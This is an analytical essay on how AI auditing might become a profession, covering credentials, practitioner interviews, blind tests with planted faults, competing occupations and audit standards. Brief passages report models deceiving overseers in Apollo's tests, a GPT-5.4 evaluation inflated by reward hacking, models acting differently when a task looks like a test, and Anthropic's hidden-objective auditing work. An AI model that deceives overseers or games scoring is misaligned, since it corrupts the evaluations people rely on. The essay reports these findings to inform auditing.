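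A recommendation is harder to fake than an advertisement, because the person who gives it risks some embarrassment. But auditing is a credence service, meaning that clients can't easily judge its quality even afterwards. They can report whether the auditor was punctual, pleasant and easy to deal with, though being easy to deal with may be a bad sign in an auditor. A recommendation from a researcher who has read the auditor's methods would be more informative. Referrals also favour firms that already have clients, so a newcomer with better skills could wait a long time for a first job.

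A track record would be better evidence than any of these marks if buyers could see it. Auditors could publish what share of their reported faults developers confirmed, and how often a serious fault later appeared in a system they had passed. Confidential contracts prevent much of this. The figures could also mislead buyers, because an auditor who takes on risky systems will probably have more failures than one who sticks to easy work.

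### Voluntary credentials in three other fields

Project managers, security testers and programme evaluators also work without a licence, and all three groups have voluntary credentials. These differ most in what candidates must do to earn them.

| Credential | Requirements | Uptake | Evidence that holders do better work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Management Professional (PMP) | About three years of leading projects for graduates, or five for people without a degree; 35 hours of training; a long, mostly multiple-choice examination | Well over a million holders worldwide | Holders earn more, but a comparison of project results found no difference |
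| CREST certificates in penetration testing | Written papers and, at the higher levels, a practical attack on a network built for the examination | Several hundred member firms | Holders have shown the skill under examination; there is little evidence about their later work |
| Credentialed Evaluator (Canada) | A graduate qualification, two years' experience and a written account of one's competencies; no examination | A few hundred holders | Little or none |

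The Project Management Institute, an American association, awards the PMP certificate. Employers often ask for it in job advertisements, so it is much more widely recognized than the British consultants' examination ever was. In the institute's own salary surveys, holders earn more. But people who take the PMP are already experienced and probably ambitious, so they might have earned more anyway. A 2011 study of IT project managers by Starkweather and Stevenson found no difference in project success between those with the PMP and those without it.

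The PMP's popularity is also ambiguous evidence. In the worked example, twice as many auditors bought the certificate after it stopped signalling competence. A credential that almost everyone in an occupation holds may be an excellent basic course, but it can't help a buyer choose between the people who hold it.

Penetration testers attack a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. CREST, a body founded in Britain, sets practical exams in which candidates have a few hours to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. For the OSCP, a competing certificate from the company OffSec, candidates have almost 24 hours to break into several machines and another day to write a report. People who have only memorised a textbook will usually fail these exams, as Spence's condition requires.

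Practical examinations are vulnerable to leaks because a realistic network is expensive to build and examiners are tempted to reuse it. In 2020, notes on CREST's examinations from a large security firm's training material appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone who has seen the answers can pass easily, whatever their skill, so a leak can make a certificate a poor signal of competence even if the examination itself hasn't changed.

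The Canadian Evaluation Society created the Credentialed Evaluator designation for people who assess whether public programmes work. Applicants describe how their education and experience meet at least 70% of the competencies in each of five areas, and two reviewers judge the application. This suits a field in which good work takes months and requires skill with people as well as statistics. But the reviewers mostly read applicants' own accounts, so an articulate applicant who produces mediocre evaluations could do well. The futurists' competency model would have the same problem if futurists used it to certify people.

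Evidence about performance is lacking partly because it is hard to measure whose evaluations or projects are better. If researchers could do this easily, clients probably could too, and they would have less need of a certificate. Practical examinations avoid some of this difficulty because candidates must do a small piece of the actual work to pass.

### What AI credentials test

AI auditors in 2026 can choose from a growing number of certificates, and most of the better-known ones mainly test knowledge. ISACA, an international association with many members in IT audit and security, offers two. One of them, Advanced in AI Audit, dates from 2025 and is for people who already hold an approved audit qualification. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam.

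ISACA's Advanced in AI Risk credential followed in 2026. According to Compare the Cloud's *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk credential as oversight lags AI adoption*, candidates must already hold one of 25 other certifications. The exam covers judging an AI system's vulnerabilities before and after deployment, assessing the effect on the business and explaining the risk to a board or regulator. ISACA also sells a review course, a manual and a database of practice questions.

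The entry requirement for these certificates filters out complete beginners, but it selects for experience in fields like IT audit and information security, and someone can have plenty of that without ever having tested a language model. ISACA launched the risk certificate alongside a poll of 681 European professionals. Compare the Cloud reports that 59% of them could not say how fast their employer could stop an AI system in a security incident. The poll is decent evidence that companies lack some of the skills, though ISACA sells the training. It doesn't show that people who earn the certificate gain those skills.

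The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate, which requires no experience and has a multiple-choice exam. Groves and colleagues give it as an example of a scheme designed for people who manage AI inside a company, not for outside auditors. It may be a very good qualification for writing a company's AI policy, but it doesn't prove to a client that the holder can audit a model.

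ForHumanity and BABL AI are closer to auditing, since both train and certify people specifically as AI auditors. ForHumanity also writes audit schemes for several AI regulations. Its training may well prepare people to apply the criteria in those schemes consistently, but clients have to decide separately whether the criteria are any good.

Brown (2026) reports in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing a way to recognise training in algorithmic auditing and is still working on its code of conduct. Recognising training could help buyers compare courses, but a good course can still produce some bad auditors.

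Brown, who runs BABL AI and sells a certificate for auditors, argues that assurance skills such as planning, gathering evidence, professional scepticism and reporting are well understood and teachable. He says the firms best placed to do the technical work often lack deep training in these skills, while firms with that training often lack the technical knowledge. If he is right, either kind of firm could collect certificates in what it already knows and still lack the other skills an audit needs.

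Accountants have similar doubts about where auditors can learn the work. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports on a panel that the English chartered accountants' institute held in May 2025. Cari Miller, who runs an AI governance research centre in the United States, told the panel that no university course existed and people had to teach themselves. She thought that certification as an auditor for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, showed that someone understood conflicts of interest and knew which controls to test. Her claim is reasonable for management-system audits, but it doesn't extend to testing a model.

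Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, told the same panel that anyone who assures an AI system should at least have used one and been involved in building one. EY lets staff try out AI on the firm's own systems first and awards them internal badges from bronze to platinum. This practical experience sounds more useful than another multiple-choice test. But outsiders can't see how hard a platinum badge is to get, so its value to a client depends entirely on EY's brand.

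ISACA's and the IAPP's multiple-choice exams don't require candidates to find an unknown fault in a working AI system. There is no good published evidence that people with any of the AI certificates audit better than people without them, partly because the certificates are so new. The certificates can still be worth having, since a common vocabulary helps auditors work together and a knowledge test can exclude people who know nothing about the subject.

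AI is also making written examinations weaker signals of competence. Current models can explain the material and write endless practice questions, which makes studying easier for everyone. If nobody supervises the examination, the models can also answer it for the candidates. The worked example suggests that once the certificate costs weaker candidates less than the extra income it brings, they will get it too, and buyers can no longer use it to tell who is competent.

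### What practitioners want from certification

*Going pro?*, a study by Groves and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence of practitioners' own views. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the researchers held 15 interviews with people who audit algorithms, evaluate models, write technical standards or provide training and certification. They asked what AI assurance is meant to achieve, what an outside profession could contribute and what would make the work go well.

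The interviewees named in the study include the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, METR's head of policy and the IAPP, so some of them had a direct interest in who certifies auditors. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and reflects people with different and possibly misaligned incentives. With 15 interviews, the study can identify the arguments but not how many practitioners hold each view.

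The interviewees agreed on technical skill, law and policy, and risk management as areas of competence, but had different priorities within them. Many thought data science and statistics were essential. One wanted people who could turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Others valued risk managers partly because they understand the difference between helping a client prepare for an audit and conducting one.

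The interviewees preferred a team of specialists because few people know all three areas well, but Groves and colleagues point out that small firms may not be able to afford one. The specialists also have to understand one another. For example, a statistician turning a legal doctrine into a test may need a lawyer to explain the doctrine in terms the statistician can use. Communicating across fields in this way seems to be a skill in itself, and individual examinations are a poor way to assess it.

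The interviewees did not agree, however, on what auditors should do. Auditors of older, predictive systems have fairly well-established methods for familiar problems such as bias. Generative models may answer the same question differently each time, so their auditors need skill in designing prompts and testing how much small changes in wording affect the answers. Auditing frontier models may require experts in biological or chemical weapons. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

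If this estimate is even roughly right, a general certificate for AI auditors has a serious problem, because someone could earn it by auditing hiring tools and then use it to sell tests of AI agents. Groves and colleagues have a similar worry, that a certified generalist will wrongly declare a system safe for use in a specialised sector such as finance. Narrow certificates would avoid this, but they could go out of date quickly. One interviewee said a certificate has to be general enough to stay valid as the field changes, but precise enough to mean something.

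Nearly all the interviewees expected some form of certification or accreditation to make auditors' services easier to sell and companies more willing to use them. One interviewee, from a multinational consulting firm, had asked a company to go through a demanding certification process, which later helped the company work with many of the consulting firm's peers too. The certificate was for a company, not a person, but the case suggests that one large customer can make a certificate worth getting.

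Other interviewees were more doubtful. One, who had a stake in certification, said some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real capability, and that it was hard to tell which were which. The certificate then becomes a credence good too. Clients who can't judge auditors have to judge certifiers instead, which is one reason accreditation of certifying bodies matters.

Experienced auditors may also see no point in taking an examination, because their clients already know how good they are. Groves and colleagues warn that a certificate could then become a sign that its holder is new to the field. Economists use the term countersignalling for cases where the best people show their quality by not bothering to prove it. A certifier could reduce the problem by persuading some respected auditors to take the examination early, though this would mainly benefit others.

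The public may overestimate how much certification already exists. In a UK survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools had to be certified before going on sale.

Many interviewees proposed their own organisation as the certifier, a role that brings fees and a great deal of influence over what counts as good work. They generally agreed that governments or national accreditation schemes should support whatever system emerged. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted public body, organisations with other priorities could capture the field.

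Interviewees proposed different ways to divide up the job. One wanted the UK's national accreditation body to set the rules for certified providers. Another thought that the industry could train people while policymakers supported their certification as auditors. Two wanted regulators to act against certified people who broke professional norms, which would help clients find out when an auditor had become careless since passing an entry examination.

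One interviewee suggested separate levels of certification for newcomers and experienced practitioners, and another suggested tracks for technical testing, risk management and law. Groves and colleagues recommend modular tracks like these, and want course designers to specify which skills every auditor needs and which belong to a specialism. The tracks fit the work much better than a single certificate would, but they would also give buyers more certificates to understand, and inexperienced buyers have trouble with the existing ones. The tracks would probably work best if a team had to cover several of them and a single body explained to clients which combination suited each kind of audit.

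Most interviewees thought regulation and market demand were the main forces that could turn AI assurance into a profession. One proposed mandatory annual audits from 2027, which would give the field time to prepare. But most were cautious about relying on regulation, because governments were moving towards deregulation at the time. They hoped companies would buy assurance to reassure customers and reduce legal risk. Groves and colleagues note that demand for outside assurance had lagged behind supply, so the market alone might not reward a certificate enough for good auditors to want one.

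### Blind tests with planted faults

Auditors could give much stronger evidence of skill by looking for undisclosed faults that someone has planted in a system. Medical laboratories already do something similar when they analyse samples whose contents the test organiser knows. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed.

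Anthropic was testing auditing methods, but a certifier could copy the design. It would have to give all candidates the same access, since a skilled team with poor access can easily do worse than a mediocre team with good access. To test auditors of hiring tools, an examiner might prepare 20 tools and plant a fault in ten of them. One might mark down applicants who had taken a career break. The ten sound tools are just as important, because without them an auditor could get full marks by reporting a fault in every tool. The examiner should therefore publish both the share of faults each auditor found and the number of false alarms.

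The test would be a good signal if incompetent auditors rarely passed it. Suppose that each attempt costs 5, and that an auditor can keep trying until they pass. The expected cost of a certificate is then:

expected cost = 5 / chance of passing each time

A competent auditor who passes 90% of the time would pay about 5.6 on average to pass. An incompetent one who passes 5% of the time would pay 100 on average, more than the extra 60 a certificate brings in the worked example, so they would not try. Competent auditors would keep over 94 out of 100, compared with 70 under the ordinary certificate. But if incompetent auditors could pass 20% of the time, they would pay only 25 on average and would keep trying until they passed. The examiner would then have to limit attempts or publish failures.

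Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. An auditor who finds eight out of ten faults could plausibly have a true success rate between about 44% and 97%, and one who finds six could easily be just as good. A test of this size can identify hopeless auditors, but it can't rank the good ones, so a league table based on it would mostly reflect luck. Examiners could combine results over several years, though the systems and the auditors' staff would change in that time.

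Examiners can also plant only the faults they think of. An auditor might be excellent at finding these but poor at noticing a new kind of failure, which may be what matters most in a frontier model. The faults have to stay secret too, as CREST's experience shows, so examiners would need to build new systems regularly. This costs money, though AI should make it cheaper. Examiners should probably let candidates use AI tools, since auditors will use them at work.

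A blind test would suit teams better than most existing certificates do. A firm could enter the same mix of statisticians, lawyers and risk managers that it sends to clients. The certifier would also need less agreement about competencies, because it would judge what the team found rather than what each member had studied. There would still be some disagreement over which faults an auditor should be able to find, but that is more useful to argue about than whose course is best.

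Established firms, like famous futurists, have little to gain from such a test. Skilled newcomers are more likely to volunteer first because they have much more to gain. Large buyers could speed up adoption by asking every bidder for a test result.

Auditors are likely to try harder when they know someone is testing them. To measure their ordinary work, an examiner would have to persuade a company to pose as a normal client and submit a faulty system. This would be slower and more expensive than an announced test, and the auditors would have to agree in advance that it might happen. But it would show whether they report a serious fault to a paying client who would rather not hear about it, which an ordinary examination of skill can't show.

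## Which occupations are competing for AI audit work

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise follows a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. An independent "auditor or evaluator" must assess whether each company's safety controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the signatories did not specify who qualifies, Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. A company could choose an accounting firm, a security assessor or a nonprofit such as METR.

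In Abbott's terms, this is a contest over jurisdiction. The competing occupations have very different expertise, and those with the most clients are mostly not the ones that know the most about AI models.

### Accountants and security auditors

Accountants argue that they should do AI audits because they already know how to check other people's claims. They are trained to plan an examination, gather evidence, stay sceptical and sign an opinion that outsiders can rely on. They also have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for examining subjects other than past accounts. Brown, whose firm BABL AI competes with them, argues that AI auditors should adopt this standard instead of inventing their own rules on independence and reporting. If Brown is right, accountants already have a good part of the abstract knowledge that Abbott thought decisive.

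The four largest accounting firms are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In June 2025 three of them were preparing to sell AI assurance, hoping to repeat the profits they had made from checking companies' environmental and social claims (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). PwC UK (2025) launched its service the next month. Deloitte (2026) expanded a range of services that combines assurance with advice, and says it serves nearly 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. It employs about 470,000 people, compared with 12,500 in the whole British AI assurance sector (UK government, 2025, *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*). Most of Deloitte's staff couldn't test a language model, but the firm can offer AI assurance to many companies that are already its clients.

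The large firms have been careful about what they promise. Pragasen Morgan of EY told Kissin that none of the four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, because as a model changes it may react differently to the same situation. Morgan also mentioned that a firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured went wrong. PwC's formal assurance covers the controls around AI, such as who approves a system and who monitors it, which is much closer to what auditors already do.

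In July 2025 the American and Canadian accountancy institutes, the AICPA and CPA Canada, argued that accountants should help develop the criteria for AI assurance (NYSSCPA, *CPA Canada, AICPA report highlights importance of closing the AI trust gap*, 2025). In December 2026 the AICPA and its British-based partner, CIMA, appointed Amy Pawlicki to lead their work on AI (O'Bannon, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*, 2026).

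The AICPA made its most important move in October 2026, when it joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up, to offer a new service. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Desai explains that it pairs AIUC's certificate for AI agents with a SOC 2 examination, which covers how well a company protects its customers' data. Only licensed accounting firms may issue SOC 2 reports. If buyers come to expect both, accountants will have an exclusive right to provide one of them without any new law.

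Security auditors sell similar work. Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, was the first authorised auditor for AIUC's standard, and it specialises in how companies control access, handle incidents and document changes. Security auditing overlaps with accountancy, because Schellman's group includes a licensed accounting firm. Sensiba, one of the hundred largest American accounting firms, gained accreditation for the same standard in November (Sensiba, 2026). Accountants and security auditors are therefore competing for the same clients with much the same methods.

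### Specialists, evaluators and researchers

Firms that only do AI assurance are a minority even in their own field, and most are probably small. The British sector's 12,500 workers are spread across the 524 suppliers reported in ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), an average of about 24 each. Specialist auditors know how to turn a legal duty into something measurable, such as the impact ratios that BABL AI checked for Eightfold. Brown reports that in audits of large online platforms under EU law, the big accounting firms coped with questions about procedure, but the field struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved. Brown has a commercial interest in technical audits, but Morgan, who works for a competitor, was similarly cautious.

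Frontier evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know how to bring out a model's full abilities. They give it suitable tools, rewrite prompts that hold it back and notice when it behaves differently because a task looks like a test. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In Apollo's best-known tests, from 2024, several leading models sometimes deceived the people in charge of them to pursue a goal. These evaluators have few potential clients because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

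The staff are also expensive. Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI but doesn't intend to conduct them itself. It is seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*), or about $460,000 per person per year, including non-salary costs. Kahn notes that people with the right mix of skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

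Government institutes do similar testing without needing fees. The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and it publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running such tests. It can draw on secret information about weapons, which private evaluators mostly can't. It competes with METR for access and influence, but it doesn't sell audits to ordinary companies, so it isn't competing with Deloitte for clients.

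Academics did some of the first AI audits. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender was wrong about darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, but almost never wrong about lighter-skinned men. Academics are free to publish such results, but their careers reward new discoveries rather than repeating the same careful check every year. Research on attacking AI systems has had few fixed procedures. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Nicholas Carlini, a former penetration tester then at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop that security testing had rules about whom to tell about a weakness and when. With AI, Carlini just wrote a paper and put it online.

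AI developers' own teams probably do more testing than anyone else. Kissin reports that developers provide most of the AI assurance in the UK. Microsoft's internal red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, had examined more than 100 of them by early 2025. These teams know their systems better than any outsider, but they can't test them independently.

They do have a lot of influence over outside work. At the same workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three kinds: a network of testers who look for new risks, specialist assessments by partners such as government institutes, and research that OpenAI supports. Each covers part of the problem, and OpenAI's staff are the ones who see all three.

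### How the contest could end

The least likely outcome is that one occupation takes over the whole field, because none has all the necessary knowledge. ICAEW's panel on AI assurance skills expected the work to be a "team sport" for data scientists, lawyers, ethicists and others. Dan Howl of BCS, the British computing institute, suggested on the panel that they could all still become professionals through a single body, perhaps a "Chartered Institute of AI Assurance".

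BCS is now well placed to bring these occupations into one profession. Its *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced in June 2026 that BCS would lead a consortium, convened by the British government, to prepare for an AI assurance profession. The consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds that a professional register is likely. The founding members include the national bodies for accreditation, standards and measurement but no accountancy body, although BCS's chief executive is also a chartered accountant. According to the government's roadmap, people might enter the profession from fields such as cybersecurity, data science, software development, internal auditing and privacy.

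In the United States, by contrast, accountants have been the most active. The usual background of an AI auditor could therefore differ between countries, as training for other professions does. The British project is at an early stage. techUK's *One year on*, a review of progress since the roadmap, reports that work on the code and the skills framework was still under way. If joining the register stays voluntary, accountants can sell the same services without joining, under their own better-known title.

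It seems much more likely that several occupations will divide the work by task than that one will take all of it. Cari Miller, the AI governance researcher on ICAEW's panel, split the work into three parts: oversight (a company's policies and how it applies them), performance (a system's accuracy and robustness) and design (how data flows through the system). An accountant could learn to audit oversight fairly quickly, but auditing performance needs a statistician and auditing design needs an engineer. Desai makes a similar distinction between assurance professionals, who understand governance and evidence, and technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them.

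Anthropic already divides the work this way. Schellman certified its management system and METR reviewed a risk report, and neither could easily have done the other's job.

One group could also work under another, as nurses have long worked under doctors. ISAE 3000 allows for this because it separates the party that measures something from the practitioner who gives an independent conclusion about it. Brown suggests that a specialist technical firm could do the measuring. Financial auditors similarly rely on actuaries when they check a company's pension liabilities. METR would then supply the figures, while an accounting firm would sign the report and deal with the client. The evaluators would still be paid, but they would lose much of their say over what their findings mean.

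The evaluators could also lead the audit and hire an accountant to check that a developer had followed its own procedures. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" might combine staff from an audit firm, a penetration testing firm and a safety nonprofit, perhaps with an academic. That would be a sensible team, but its members would have to agree on who decides what goes in the report. If the signatories of the White House accord publish their auditors' reports, the names signed on them will be good early evidence of who is working for whom.

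Established professions could also absorb AI auditing and sell it as one of their services, so that it never becomes a separate occupation. Futurists feared this outcome from "McKinseyization". Established professions are already absorbing compliance work. Aprio, another American accounting firm, gained accreditation in July 2026 to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). ISACA's audit certificate similarly adds to a qualification that candidates already hold, so they can remain IT auditors who also look at AI.

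I suspect accountants and security auditors will absorb most compliance work, while frontier testing will stay separate for at least a few years. Specialist firms like BABL AI have the most to lose, because larger competitors can copy the procedural part of their work and frontier evaluators have a stronger claim to the hardest technical part.

### Compliance auditing and frontier testing

The table compares the two kinds of work as they usually are in 2026.

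| | Compliance auditing | Frontier testing |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does this company or system meet a law or standard? | What can this model do, and could it cause serious harm? |
| Clients | Employers, banks, software vendors and many others | A few developers, and some governments |
| Methods | Reading documents, interviewing staff, sampling records, doing set calculations | Designing tasks, improving prompts and tools, studying the model's reasoning |
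| Result | An opinion or a certificate | A measurement or a warning, often with no pass mark |
| Usual way in | A qualification in audit, security or privacy, then an AI certificate | Research or engineering, with published work as proof |

The most important difference between these occupations is probably how people enter them. A researcher who wants to test frontier models has no reason to spend years qualifying as an IT auditor first, and an employer who needs a bias audit soon doesn't care about the auditor's publications. People who train separately tend not to see each other as colleagues, and Larson thought that an occupation needed common training before it could make a common claim to the work.

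The methods also change at different speeds. A procedure for auditing a management system can last for years with small revisions, so it makes sense to write it down, teach it and examine people on it. A test of what AI models can do may become useless within months because the newest models get nearly everything right. Frontier evaluators therefore spend much of their time building new tests, which is closer to research than to auditing.

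But a complete split would be dangerous, as the White House accord shows. Its signatories promised controls to monitor risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the external auditor has to judge whether these controls work. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. An accountant could confirm that staff ran the test on schedule and reported the result to the board, without noticing that the test was far too easy. A frontier evaluator might notice that but not check whether staff had skipped the test for one release.

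The AICPA and AIUC's joint offer already combines quarterly technical tests of AI agents with the usual examination of controls. Ordinary companies are starting to use agents that can do serious damage, so their auditors will need some of the evaluators' skills. The British roadmap also describes auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession, which would include both groups. They could share a register, as England's physicians and surgeons came to do after starting as separate professions.

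### When software runs the tests

Software can now do some of the harder work of testing AI systems. Microsoft's red team developed PyRIT, a free tool that helps testers automate attacks on generative models. In July 2025 Anthropic described AI agents that audit other models. One agent attempted a version of the hidden-objective exercise that Anthropic had earlier set for human teams. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many attempts. A second agent wrote its own tests, which distinguished a model with a planted fault from a normal one 88% of the time.

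Those agents used 2025 models, and newer models would probably do better. Anthropic has since released Petri, a free tool that needs only a plain-language description of a situation. One AI model then acts out the situation with the model under test, and another scores the conversation.

As tests get cheaper to run, an auditor who only runs them will find it hard to charge much. Choosing the right tests, noticing when a result is misleading and working out what it implies have more lasting value. Software could run every task in METR's suite, for example, but someone would still have to choose how to analyse the results.

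Several occupations are already moving their claims in this direction. Brown places assurance in a layer above testing, where an independent practitioner judges the test evidence. CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026), from a group of British and Irish accountancy bodies, says accountants remain responsible for what their AI tools produce. EY has been automating more of its financial audit work and, according to Cohn's *EY leverages AI for audit* (2026), is turning its auditors into AI developers. Brown and the accountancy bodies have an obvious interest in saying that human judgement matters most, though they may well be right.

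Software might also learn to exercise judgement, however. Anthropic's second agent was already deciding what to measure, which is part of choosing tests. If agents also learn to interpret results well, human auditors may be needed mainly for accountability, meaning that someone can sue, fine or expel whoever signed the report. Accountants are well prepared for this because they have licences to lose and insurance to pay claims. They could then win audit work without understanding AI models as well as METR does.

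An auditor who relies on such tools must also check them. If the auditor uses a developer's agent to test the same developer's model, the agent might share the model's blind spots. The auditor could first plant known faults in a few models and count how many the agent misses. An auditor who can do this has a skill that the software's other users may lack.

Automation could make that skill rarer. Junior auditors get much of the supervised practice that Wilensky valued by running routine tests and finding out why some went wrong. A firm that gives all those tests to agents will save money immediately, but ten years later it may have few people left who can tell when an agent has tested the wrong thing.

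## Who writes the standards that auditors apply

Junior staff or software can run a test once somebody has worked out how. People who write standards do this for a whole field by turning questions that need judgement into steps that others can follow and check.

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, depended on a judgement that a standard could settle. The estimate was about 13 hours at first. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring to get credit without doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A standard could require every evaluator to review successful runs and discard the hacked ones, which would make their figures more similar. But the people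 writing the standard, rather than each evaluator, would then decide what counts as hacking, so their identity and interests matter a great deal.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys which found that AI auditors lack shared standards and tools. The companies that signed the White House accord therefore have to hire auditors before anyone has agreed what an audit should involve.

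### Process, competence and results

A standard can specify the process, the auditor's competence or the result. A process standard lists steps, such as which records to read and how many times to repeat a test. Following these steps leaves a paper trail, so others can easily check that the auditor did so. But an auditor can complete every step and still miss a fault, because the steps were badly chosen or the auditor stopped thinking.

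A competence standard sets requirements for the people or firms that do the work and lets them choose their methods. This suits a field whose methods change quickly, but a requirement such as a multiple-choice examination may measure the wrong thing.

A result standard sets a score or threshold, like the 0.80 in the four-fifths rule. IEEE, an engineers' association, is drafting a more ambitious one that would score AI systems on principles such as robustness, transparency and fairness, and account for how these affect one another. Its working group approved a first draft in April 2026. Buyers would probably prefer a score to a description of procedures. But a score is also the easiest thing to game, and Brundage and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the idea that people who have to meet a target will pursue it and neglect what it was supposed to measure.

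MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, plans to offer developers private practice tests to help them adjust a model and a private official test that will produce a verified result. Practice can lead a developer to fix real faults, but enough of it could produce a model that does well on the kind of question in the tests and badly on others.

### ISO 20700 and the quality of consulting

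Management consultants have had an international standard, ISO 20700, since 2017. An ISO project committee wrote it, and any interested national standards body had the right to send representatives. *Guidelines for management consultancy services* lists Loizou, who led one task group, as "CMC Cyprus". CMC stands for certified management consultant.

The standard covers the contracting, execution and closure stages of a project. At the contracting stage, for example, it recommends that the consultant and client agree on the services, the work plan, each side's responsibilities and the criteria for accepting the work. This is good advice, because a client with no written record of what the consultant promised will find it hard to complain later.

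ISO's *Guidelines for management consultancy services* (2017) leaves consultants "free to use their own methods and approaches". It consists of guidance, and its criteria for judging a firm's capability appear only as examples in an annex. The text describes itself as "based on outcomes" and gives higher profitability as an example of an outcome, but it sets no minimum for profitability or any other result. A consultant could write a good contract, keep the client informed and close the project properly while still giving bad advice.

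This was probably the most that such a varied industry could agree on. The standard applies to everyone from sole traders to corporations' internal departments, and one of its stated aims is to protect "innovation and differentiation". To test quality, the committee would have had to decide which consultants' methods work, and some members' own methods might have failed.

Vague standards also last. ISO confirmed the 2017 text in October 2022, and India adopted it without changes the following month (Bureau of Indian Standards' *Guidelines for Management Consultancy Services* (2022)). AI auditors could easily write a similar standard on agreeing the scope, managing conflicts of interest and reporting clearly. Clients would benefit from clearer contracts but still couldn't tell a good auditor from a bad one.

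### The chain behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is stricter because a company can fail to meet it. Each accredited certificate relies on a chain of several organisations, each checking the one before it.

| Who checks | Whom they check | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| A certifier, such as BSI or Schellman | The company that develops or uses AI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
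| An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States | The certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Other countries' accreditation bodies, through peer assessment | The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the newest of these standards. ISO (2025) wrote it to supplement ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. It sets requirements for auditors' skills, independence, confidentiality and procedures.

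BSI (2025) presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. The concern is reasonable, since a certifier that sold certificates to anyone who paid would damage all the others. BSI also has a large commercial interest. As the UK's national standards body, it convened the British experts who helped write the standard, and it publishes it. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page offers that standard, training in it, an assessment to prepare for certification, and certification.

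Two members of BSI's AI committee commented on the new standard in ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025). Sam De Silva, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought it could become a cornerstone of AI assurance. Esther Mallowah, who heads technology policy at ICAEW, cautioned that it covers only audits against ISO/IEC 42001, although people sometimes assume it applies to every kind of AI audit.

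No step in certification or accreditation requires anyone to test a model. The certifier could pass a company that faithfully ran a useless test, and the accreditation body wouldn't notice, because its job is to assess the certifier. Extra layers of checking make cheating less likely, but they can't make up for what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out.

The certificate is also weak evidence of whether a particular product is legal. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard focuses on an organisation's practices, whereas the EU's AI Act applies to the development and use of individual AI systems.

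### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues instead start with how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusion about a frontier developer. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) specify how much auditors need to see, and for how long, to justify each degree of confidence. The costs and dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs highly uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | Cost | Feasible |
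|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, the ability to switch safety filters off, and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
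| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and visits at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly trust what the company tells them. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. They should catch an obvious discrepancy between the company's policies and its documents, but they could miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or a system nobody told them about.

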